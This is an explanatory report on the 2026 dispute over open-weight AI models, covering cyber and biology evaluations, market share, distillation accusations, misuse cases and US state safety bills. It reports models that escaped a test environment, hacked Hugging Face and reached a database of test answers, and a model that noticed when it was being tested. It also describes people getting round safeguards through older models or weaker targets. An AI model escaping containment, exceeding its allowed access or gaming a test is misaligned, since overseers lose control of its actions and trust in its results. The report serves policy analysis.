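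LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that on biology tasks Kimi K3 referred to being tested far more often than Claude or the GPT models did, and continued to do so when the company removed references to evaluation from the task. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could look safer, or more capable, than it will be in use. The source is a company's blog post about its own benchmarks, but the finding is a good reason to test Kimi K3 in more than one way before trusting its biology results.

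Moonshot published the weights eleven days after launching the model, which gave two governments enough time to jointly test it for cyber risk and publish a result, though they had no power to delay the release. A thorough biology trial takes much longer, and Active Site's laboratory work alone lasted eight weeks. A rule that required such a trial for every model would therefore cause long delays. Relying on automated tests instead could work within days, but would miss the difference between answering questions and doing laboratory work.

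### Attackers and defenders

None of these experiments measured whether defenders or attackers gain more. The cyber tests show what a model can do when asked to attack, and the biology trials measured only tasks that help to make a virus. An experiment could give the same open model to teams attacking and defending a network and compare how much each side improved. It would still miss slower effects, such as a small hospital's delay in installing an update.

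The gap that AISI measured is the most useful evidence so far. If closed models gain a new cyber ability four to seven months before open ones, defenders with access to the closed models can use that time to find and fix flaws. This supports keeping the most capable cyber models closed for a while, but not forever. The July letter's signatories could also fairly say that a small company without access to the closed models gets nothing from the head start.

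ExploitBench shows that the danger is likely to fall on those who are slow to update their software. The model sees both the flawed software and the official fix, so the test resembles an attacker who studies an update and targets people who have not installed it. A model that does this quickly shortens the time everyone has to update. That may leave too little time for a factory with old machines, even if well-run companies can keep up.

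AISI estimated that a full run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was considerably weaker, but someone could make about 70 attempts with it for the cost of one with Claude. Repeated attempts are useful to anyone searching code in private, including defenders checking their own. They are less useful against a live network, where failures may alert the victim, as Wallace and colleagues also point out.

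Defenders have started to use open models for this kind of work. Cisco, a maker of networking and security equipment, has released open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code, The Next Web reports. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, and his company's use of GLM-5.2 after its own breach is a real example. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

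Delangue is right that a fix can protect many users at once, but only if they install it, so the letter's argument is stronger for software that updates automatically than for hospitals or power stations. In biology, Amodei's concern that vaccines take years is plausible, though the trials provide no estimate of how much current open models shorten an attacker's work. He wants testing before release to settle the question. Such tests can show how much a model would help an attacker, but not how quickly a country could respond, which depends on its laboratories, factories and health services.

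## Open-weight models in use: market share, copying claims and security incidents

Records of use can show whether people choose open-weight models, what they pay and what has gone wrong, but not all use is recorded. Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns Kimi K3, the model that brought the dispute over Chinese open weights to a head.

### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the download. If Moonshot trained it on 40 trillion tokens, the rule of six operations per active weight per token gives about 2.5 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold but a quarter of the American threshold of 10^26. The model that alarmed Washington could therefore fall outside every US text that relies on that threshold, though reinforcement learning may have added substantially to the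 total.

Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Because Moonshot had published the weights, other companies could serve the customers it could not. When Willison (2026) described the release in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, a coding session with two million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost $9. Competition among providers had not yet lowered the price, although it was too early to expect much.

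The licence may limit that competition. It requires companies that resell access to sign a separate agreement once their revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $20 million over 12 months. A year earlier, the licence for Kimi K2 required large users only to display the model's name.

Moonshot admitted in its announcement that people using K3 would notice it falling short of the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. An analyst told MarketWatch that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was better and cheaper than K3. K3 was also well behind on cyber capabilities in the joint British and American tests.

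K3 set off calls for restrictions anyway, partly because Chinese models were already gaining users abroad (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). A government that wanted to act also had little time, because Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 27 July. Krywko reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". Soon afterwards, OpenAI signed the letter defending open weights.

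According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the White House backed open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of copying Fable. Treating the two issues separately would let it act against particular Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models in general.

### The gap between open and closed models by December 2026

Moonshot announced a retrained version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's new Muse Wonder on the Intelligence Index, a combined score published by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot had not yet released the weights and planned to do so on 4 November. By mid-November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a closed model that scored higher on the index.

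At the start of December, the best open-weight models were therefore behind the best closed models but ahead of some that closed developers had recently sold as their best. AISI had found a gap of four to seven months when it tested GLM-5.2's cyber abilities. The two results are compatible because the index covers general ability, and a developer can catch up in coding or financial analysis before it does in hacking.

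Moonshot may also have widened the cyber gap on purpose. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company limited K3.1 Pro's hacking ability amid growing fear of AI-powered attacks. Franzen nevertheless lists software security among the model's strengths, and much of what helps a defender find a flaw also helps an attacker. If the curbs are refusals that Moonshot added after training, people who download the weights can probably remove them.

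### Who uses open-weight models, and what they pay

People often combine several measurements that count different things to claim that Chinese models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from under 2% in late 2024 to over half by June 2026.

The low starting figure comes from a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, which later signed the July letter. According to ARY News' summary, *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, Chinese open models had 1.2% of use in late 2024 and reached nearly 30% at times in 2025. "Global usage" in that headline means usage on OpenRouter.

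*One year of OpenRouter* (CodeSOTA, 2026) uses the weekly token counts that OpenRouter publishes for each supplier. It reports that Chinese developers' share among the nine largest suppliers rose from 15% to 52% in the year to mid-April 2026. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) also gives a share above 50% by summer, but says Chinese open models had only a small fraction as late as March, which is hard to reconcile with the other two sources. The rise was clearly large, but it is uncertain when Chinese models passed half.

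The closed developers did not lose business in absolute terms. CodeSOTA found that total volume grew about elevenfold in the year, so if everyone else's share fell from 85% to 48%, their volume still grew about sixfold.

OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to compare models and switch between them easily, which probably makes them more sensitive to price than most users. The data miss a great deal of closed-model use because they exclude people who use the ChatGPT app and companies that buy directly from Anthropic or through their own cloud accounts. They also miss the most private open-model use, by people who run downloaded models on their own machines. The data therefore cannot establish the global share of either open or closed models.

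Token share is also a poor measure of spending. A column in Fortune (2026) cites an analysis in which Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending. On those figures, customers paid about seven times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for all others on average. Asplund found that OpenRouter's own revenue per token fell by about 60% as cheaper models spread.

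These figures give the July letter's signatories good evidence that open weights lower the cost of ordinary work. They also suggest that many developers still pay much more for closed models when a task is hard enough.

### The distillation allegations

Developers of closed models say some of their competitors' progress comes from using those closed models. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

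Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and traces of the infrastructure behind them. It says the data in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. None of the three accused companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations.

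Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in a June letter. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the accusation for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. On 22 July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and some credited K3's technical innovations instead, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

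In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies claimed that distillation was at the core of these companies' development strategies, and that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train K2 and K3. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models, Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

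Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the most specific public figures, with totals for five of the seven developers Anthropic accuses. The totals cover different periods, so the daily averages make a fairer comparison. For Alibaba and Moonshot, the averages assume the count covers all 92 days from May to July.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges counted | Average per day |
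|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days. Moonshot allegedly saved some of the exchanges and recovered Claude's hidden reasoning from them for training. DeepSeek did something similar, according to Anthropic. If so, customers who chose a Chinese model unknowingly had their data sent to an American company, and some usage that analysts attributed to Kimi was really Claude's. The known number of requests is too small to change OpenRouter's overall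 figures.

The public evidence is stronger for copying in general than for Kratsios's charge. Anthropic says that the campaigns it attributed to specific developers targeted its Opus models, and that most of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus. In Anthropic's only distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos model, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's cyber skills but gave up because of the safeguards. The government may have evidence from other companies or from intelligence work, but it has not published enough for outsiders to confirm that Fable's outputs went into K3. Anthropic's count for Moonshot also includes exchanges after K3's launch, which cannot have contributed to the original model.

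China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations in a statement translated in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry said that there was no evidence, that Chinese models had come out too soon after American ones to be copies, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET notes that the ministry both denied the practice and called it common. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique and threatened countermeasures against any sanctions (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

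The ministry's timing argument has some force against the claim about Fable, a recent model, but much less against the wider allegations. Anthropic had been detecting large campaigns since at least February, and a developer can keep training on a competitor's outputs until shortly before a launch. The complaint about a double standard doesn't address the alleged use of fake accounts and stolen payment cards, which would be fraud whether or not such training is legal.

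Even complete logs could show only that a company collected 23 million answers, not how much those answers improved its model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly notes that Anthropic's figures do not measure how important distillation is across China's AI industry. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. That makes a large effect plausible, though Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion.

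Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a more testable prediction that Kratsios made in April. He expected models built on distillation to lose ground as American companies got better at detecting it. Anthropic has since made Claude's reasoning harder to extract and blocked more of the accounts used for distillation. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, they should fall further behind over the next year. K3.1 Pro's October score does not show this happening yet, but the best countermeasures were only months old. Tighter chip controls could also make Chinese developers fall behind.

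Anthropic also treats distillation as a safety problem. It found that a model distilled from a frontier model could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when few of the exchanges concerned those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards did not carry over to the distilled model. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai allegedly chose Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model for its cyber campaign because it considered their safeguards weaker. Weak safeguards on closed models may therefore help dangerous abilities spread to downloadable ones.

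### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious publicly known security incident in this dispute involved closed models. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model, with their usual refusals reduced. On 11 July 2026, the models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they reached a database holding the test answers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face shut them out two days later and disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI identified its own models as responsible on 21 July.

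The models exploited at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems, according to *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, but Epoch AI argued that existing tests and expert assessments had already suggested frontier models could do this.

Supporters of open weights focused on the response to the incident. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reported in its subheading that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model on its own machines, and the Open Secure AI Alliance formed within a week of OpenAI's disclosure. Supporters could also argue that keeping weights private had not protected anyone, since the models involved had been neither stolen nor published.

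People who want tighter controls can draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. OpenAI had to reduce its models' refusals for the test, and anyone can remove refusals from a downloaded model. Open models probably couldn't have carried out such an attack in July, because K3 was far behind at building exploits. If a later open model can, the victim may have no developer to ask who was responsible. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it because OpenAI controlled the models and came forward.

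The incident supports rules on how developers test dangerous models at least as much as it supports rules on release. The models caused the damage before OpenAI had released one of them, so requiring tests before release would not have prevented it. With poor containment, such a requirement might make these accidents more common.

### Misuse of closed and open models

Anthropic's September account also describes how criminals and governments misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. A suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Chinese app studio used more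 than 4,700 fake dating profiles to talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but in several of these cases the harm had already begun. A closed service gives the developer a chance to notice a pattern, cut off the user and warn others, but it does not prevent all serious misuse.

The biology cases bear more directly on marginal risk. A researcher outside the United States spent several weeks using Claude to plan work on bird flu, including changes that might help the virus spread among mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used older, weaker ones. Anthropic judged that the older models gave limited, mostly clerical help, and it does not treat its biology cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

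This researcher stayed with Claude, where Anthropic could eventually see the messages. Someone else in the same position might switch to an open-weight model, and the better that model is, the less protection the filters provide. One case can't show how often this happens, and people doing legitimate research have the same reason to switch.

Public examples of misused open-weight models are fewer and were mostly discovered in other ways. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware that used a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model to generate commands to run on infected computers. Investigators could identify the model because the malware contained the instructions it sent to the model and contacted a copy hosted through Hugging Face. In 2024, researchers at institutions linked to China's army published a paper about a military intelligence tool they had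 built on an early Llama model. Meta banned military use of the model but might never have known about the tool without the paper.

This difference in visibility makes a count of known cases misleading. Suppose 100 criminals use a closed model and another 100 use an open one. If the closed model's developer detects 30% of its cases and outsiders discover 1% of the open-model cases, the public record will contain 30 cases of closed misuse and one of open misuse, even though the true numbers are equal. Without other evidence, neither supporters nor opponents of open weights can tell from the shortage of known cases whether misuse is rare or mostly undetected.

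Anthropic chose its most notable cases to report, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate of misuse. It also sells the kind of monitored access that the cases make look useful. Its logs show what attackers asked Claude to do, but not what they would have achieved with another model or none. Estimating that would require a comparison group, which the laboratory trials had.

Companies that host K3 could close part of the gap in the record by looking for abuse much as Anthropic does. The model is too large for most people to run themselves, so most users probably reach it through Moonshot or another provider. A banned user could switch hosts unless the hosts shared information. A well-funded group with its own hardware is the most able to use a model this size, and it would still leave no logs for anyone else to examine.

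## State bills: what companies asked for and what changed

The clearest case of an AI company changing a state bill is Anthropic's effect on California's SB 1047 in August 2024, because the bill's sponsor publicly credited the company. For most later bills, the record shows that lawmakers changed the text after a company asked for something, but not that they did so because of the request. Lawmakers weakened the 2025 California and New York bills before finalizing them. In 2026, Illinois and the Massachusetts Senate went further than either bill, with support from some of the largest developers.

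### SB 1047

Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047 in 2024, as did the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI development. Their most specific complaint was about released weights. Meta argued that making developers responsible for copies of their models that others had retrained would discourage companies from releasing weights at all. Start-up founders also objected that a developer could face perjury charges over its safety filings.

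In a letter on 23 July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. At that point, the bill let the attorney general sue a developer over an inadequate safety plan even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic thought the science of testing was too young for a state to set standards for these plans. It preferred to let companies design their own plans and hold them liable if a catastrophe followed. The quality of a company's plan would then count for or against it in court.

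The threat of damages would give a company a strong reason to be careful, provided it expected to stay in business after a lawsuit. But no developer could pay for a pandemic, so the threat would not work for the worst harms.

Wiener accepted a set of amendments on 15 August and said that they included a number of Anthropic's proposals, though not all of them.

| Objection or request | Change to the bill | Evidence of a link |
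|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no penalties before harm | Penalties only for violations that cause harm or imminent danger, though the attorney general could still seek court orders | Wiener credited Anthropic with several of the August changes |
| Anthropic: drop the planned Frontier Model Division, a new state agency | Agency dropped; a smaller board takes over some of its work | As above |
| Anthropic: "reasonable assurance" of safety is too strict a standard | Developers must take "reasonable care" | As above |
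| Start-ups: no perjury charges | Criminal penalty removed | Sequence only |
| Open-source developers: nobody can shut down other people's copies | Shutdown duty covers only copies the developer controls | Wiener gave their concerns as the reason |
| Open-source developers and start-ups: fine-tuners could become liable | Fine-tuners take on a developer's duties only above $10 million in cost | Wiener presented it as protection for start-ups that fine-tune open models |

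The last two changes helped people who use open-weight models more than companies that publish them. Meta would still have had to anticipate what a start-up might do with a retrained Llama model, so it had little reason to drop its opposition.

On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain. The letter stopped short of an endorsement, though people often count it as one. The same day, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener opposing the bill. Kwon argued that Congress should handle the risks of frontier AI and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive companies out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. The bill applied to any company doing business in California, so a developer could not have avoided it by moving to another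 state.

Newsom's reasons for the veto overlapped only partly with the companies' objections. He complained that the bill would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). He also argued that a rule for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Taken literally, that is an argument for covering more models. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so the size test can't have been the decisive problem. The duty not to release a dangerous model, which SB 53 drops, is more likely to have been. But that is an inference from the two texts, and it doesn't establish how much the companies' lobbying mattered.

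### SB 53

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a bill on whistleblowers and public computing. Wiener turned it into a transparency bill in July, after a report commissioned by Newsom recommended more disclosure. The July version required independent audits starting in 2030. Business groups opposed it, including TechNet, a trade association whose members included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

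Lawmakers then made four cuts to the bill, which they said were meant to address opponents' concerns. They removed the audits. They raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, so a company with $200 million in revenue, for example, would not have to publish a framework. They excluded models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer, so the legislature has to act if the threshold becomes outdated. In its explanation, the legislature attributed the cuts to industry opposition but did not say which company asked for which cut.

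One change broadened the bill instead of narrowing it. The July draft defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the final law counts more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The definition mainly affects what companies must assess and report, so broadening it costs them much less than requiring an audit would.

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, after the audit requirement had been removed. It was the first major developer to do so, and it broke with its own trade association. The endorsement shows only that Anthropic accepted transparency duties, most of which it was already meeting voluntarily.

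OpenAI's position on SB 53 is less clear. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a law the company opposed. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI ultimately endorsed it, and the company now lists it among the laws it has supported. The best evidence from before the signing is a letter to Newsom of 11 August 2025 from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). In it, OpenAI asks California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if the developer follows certain federal or international ones, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The company doesn't oppose SB 53 by name in the letter.

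OpenAI had signed the EU code and had a testing agreement with CAISI, so this proposal would have let it meet California's requirements without doing anything new. Meta had refused to sign the code. If California had agreed, SB 53 would mainly have affected companies that had stayed out of the voluntary schemes.

The final law contains a much narrower version of the idea. If California designates a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to its own, developers can satisfy the state rule by following the federal one. The law makes no such allowance for frameworks or transparency reports, and signing the EU code doesn't count as compliance. The change partly matches OpenAI's request, but other companies had also complained about duplicate rules, so the letter may not have caused it.

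After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs praised its treatment of start-ups but objected that it still regulated how companies develop models.

In August 2026, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI went further and asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Its proposals included monitoring models during training and requiring developers to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models had bypassed during development or testing. The request became public on 22 August, nine days before the legislature's session ended, which left almost no time to pass anything that year. OpenAI may still have meant it seriously, since the notice rule addresses the kind of breach it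 had just disclosed.

### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53, and New York's text was stricter. A version published by the New York State Senate would have required large developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and to keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. An earlier version also required third-party evaluations, but CSIS reports that lawmakers removed this provision after fierce opposition.

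A partner at Andreessen Horowitz publicly attacked the bill as soon as it passed. Anthropic took no official position, but its co-founder Jack Clark worried that the bill was too broad and could put smaller companies at risk. Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, disagreed because it covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on training. Given that threshold, the concern about smaller companies seems to have had little basis.

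Most of the softening of New York's RAISE Act came after the legislature had voted. In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that lawmakers later pass changes to it. In December 2025, Governor Hochul's office proposed replacing much of RAISE with wording from California's SB 53, and the version signed in March 2026 is close to that law. The duty to implement adequate safeguards became a duty to publish a framework and follow it. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. A $500 million revenue test replaced the test based on training costs.

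New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and its new rule-writing office. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law when Hochul signed it in December.

OpenAI takes some credit for this. Lehane told Politico's *The next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that the company's effort to shape state policy had already succeeded in California and New York. As a lobbyist, he has reasons to exaggerate that success, and Hochul had her own reasons to copy a law that another Democratic governor had just signed. Still, New York ended up with the kind of text OpenAI wanted. By then, a political group with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president was also campaigning against Bores.

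### Illinois

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes. A developer whose frontier model contributed to mass deaths or enormous damage would not have been liable if it had published its safety plan and transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

Suppose attackers use a model to shut down a regional power grid, and the developer never ran a cyber test that all its competitors run. In an ordinary negligence case, the victims could argue that a careful company would have tested. Under SB 3444, they would have had to prove recklessness, which usually means that the company knew of a serious danger and ignored it. A company that hadn't tested might be better protected than one that had tested and found something worrying. This protection would have been particularly valuable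 to open-weight developers, which can't intervene once someone misuses a copy.

OpenAI defended the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while keeping the technology widely available, and as a step toward consistent rules. Anthropic opposed it and argued that transparency should come with accountability rather than replace it. That fits its position in 2024, when it wanted regulation to rely mainly on liability after an incident.

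Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass and that its approach to corporate liability was markedly weak. Their criticism of the required safety plan was reasonable, because a promise to publish a plan means little if nobody checks the plan's quality. Fortune compares the bill, which had no provisions on children, with SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

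The two companies agreed on a third bill, SB 315, which requires an annual outside audit. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that both had endorsed it by late May, when the Illinois House passed it unanimously. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, opposed it along with other trade groups. Build American AI, part of a political operation with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, endorsed it only after the vote. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

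OpenAI had backed a bill that would have protected it from lawsuits and, within about six weeks, another, SB 315, that added a duty to undergo outside audits. These positions are compatible, because a company could reasonably accept audits in exchange for less exposure in court, and many regulated industries would like that bargain. But OpenAI did not make its support for SB 315 conditional on a liability shield, and its endorsement helped establish that the largest developers could accept outside audits. Only eight months earlier, California had removed an outside audit requirement from SB 53, even though the audits would not have started until 2030.

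### Massachusetts

Senator Barry Finegold's early Massachusetts bill, *Senate No. 2630* (2025), left outside audits optional, as California does. In 2026, lawmakers moved the subject into a large economic development bill, and two stronger versions appeared.

Anthropic reportedly backed a version with independent testing every six months, public findings and enforcement by the attorney general. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, which Representative Mark Cusack offered in the House, has all three features. Its text has square brackets around one deadline, as drafts sent out for comment often do, so Cusack may have started from someone else's model bill. Nothing public shows that Anthropic wrote it. The House passed its economic development bill 148 to 2 on 8 July without any provisions on frontier AI, so the amendment got no further there.

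Cusack's amendment would have closed two gaps in California's law. It would have classed a developer as large if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so a company that gave its models away could not have avoided the main duties by earning little. A large developer would also have had to publish its risk assessments when it released a model with much weaker safeguards than its equally capable earlier one. That would probably have covered a company that first sold access to a frontier model and later published the weights.

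The Massachusetts Senate's committee draft required neither audits nor independent evaluations. On 23 July, Senator Rush's amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), added both. Large developers would have to publish a risk report, update it every 180 days, and hire outside evaluators at least every 120 days. That means about three evaluations a year, compared with two under Cusack's amendment. The evaluators would publish their findings with limited redactions. The Senate passed its bill on 24 July.

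The evaluators' job would resemble that of an IVO under the FRONTIER Act. If a company's framework commits it to testing a model for dangerous biology skills with a multiple-choice exam, an Illinois auditor can confirm that the company gave the exam. A Massachusetts evaluator could say that the exam is a poor test, examine the model directly and conclude that the company has underestimated the risk. The evaluator would also have to judge how well the model can automate AI research. Developers could pay their evaluators, as they pay auditors in Illinois, provided the fee didn't depend on the result.

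Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026). Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) reports that on 18 and 19 August OpenAI wrote to Finegold and the committee negotiating the final bill, urging them to copy Illinois instead. Google also opposed the independent model evaluations, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

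OpenAI's documented position was to support annual audits and oppose the separate evaluations proposed in Massachusetts. Donnie Fowler, who runs its state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it several times a year. OpenAI is sometimes said to have endorsed a rival Massachusetts text with no outside checks, but its documented position accepts more oversight than that.

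Fowler mainly argued that the evaluations would slow the release of models that could help defenders against cyberattacks. The Senate text gives this little support. It sets a schedule for evaluations but does not require one before a launch, and the state could not use the findings to halt development. Evaluations would still take time from senior safety staff, and some would be hard to do well on this schedule. For example, the laboratory work for a trial like Active Site's would take nearly half of a 120-day cycle.

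OpenAI's argument about expertise is stronger. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published a week before the Senate amendment, the company said that highly technical reviews belong with federal experts who have access to classified systems. An evaluator judging biological risk may well need information that a state can't provide. The Senate's answer was to have the attorney general set standards for evaluators and explore licensing them. However, the plan for this could arrive as late as a year after the act took effect, and the evaluations could begin in January 2027.

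Massachusetts had enacted neither version by early December 2026. Members of both chambers had been negotiating since 30 July, and the House text still had no AI provisions, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The bill dies with the session if the chambers don't agree on a final version and pass it by 5 January. One House negotiator has said lawmakers may not finish all the bills in conference. Governor Maura Healey, who is trying to attract AI companies to the state, would also have to accept the safeguards, which she left out of her original proposal.

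### OpenAI's "reverse federalism" and Anthropic's support for stronger bills

Under OpenAI's strategy, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism", several large states would pass nearly identical laws that together work as a national standard until Congress adopts one. In July, Lehane listed the parts that states should copy: a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. Lehane said that anything much beyond these risked "policy creep".

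This approach has advantages. A company that has to meet four definitions of a safety incident will spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on safety, and regulators can learn from each other more easily if their laws match. But the approach also puts pressure on any state that wants to be the first to adopt stronger rules. If ten states copied Illinois, a legislator who proposed stronger rules in an eleventh would be creating a patchwork, even if the rules were good.

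OpenAI has come to support stricter rules over time. California and New York don't require audits, so the list Lehane published in July matched the Illinois law, and OpenAI had added audits to its proposed standard only once a state was about to require them. Transformer argued in May that Illinois had also made audits the minimum that safety groups would accept in a federal deal. In early 2025, Obsolete reports, OpenAI had asked Washington for a "purely voluntary" national framework that would override state laws.

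By September OpenAI had changed its position again, endorsing four California bills that had already passed the legislature in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). It acknowledged that it had not supported some of them before, and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. By OpenAI's description, one of the bills, SB 813, sets up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. OpenAI still preferred the federal government to require such assessments, but accepted that California could help build the system in the meantime. It opposed, however, the Massachusetts Senate's proposal to make developers hire a qualified assessor every four months.

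Anthropic has treated each state law as a base for the next one, endorsing transparency requirements in California, then audits in Illinois, then evaluations in Massachusetts. In 2024 it asked Wiener to remove from SB 1047 the penalties that applied before any harm. The Massachusetts bill includes such penalties, so the company has evidently become more willing to accept enforcement before harm occurs. But SB 1047 would also have forbidden developers to release a dangerous model, and none of the bills Anthropic has endorsed since would do that.

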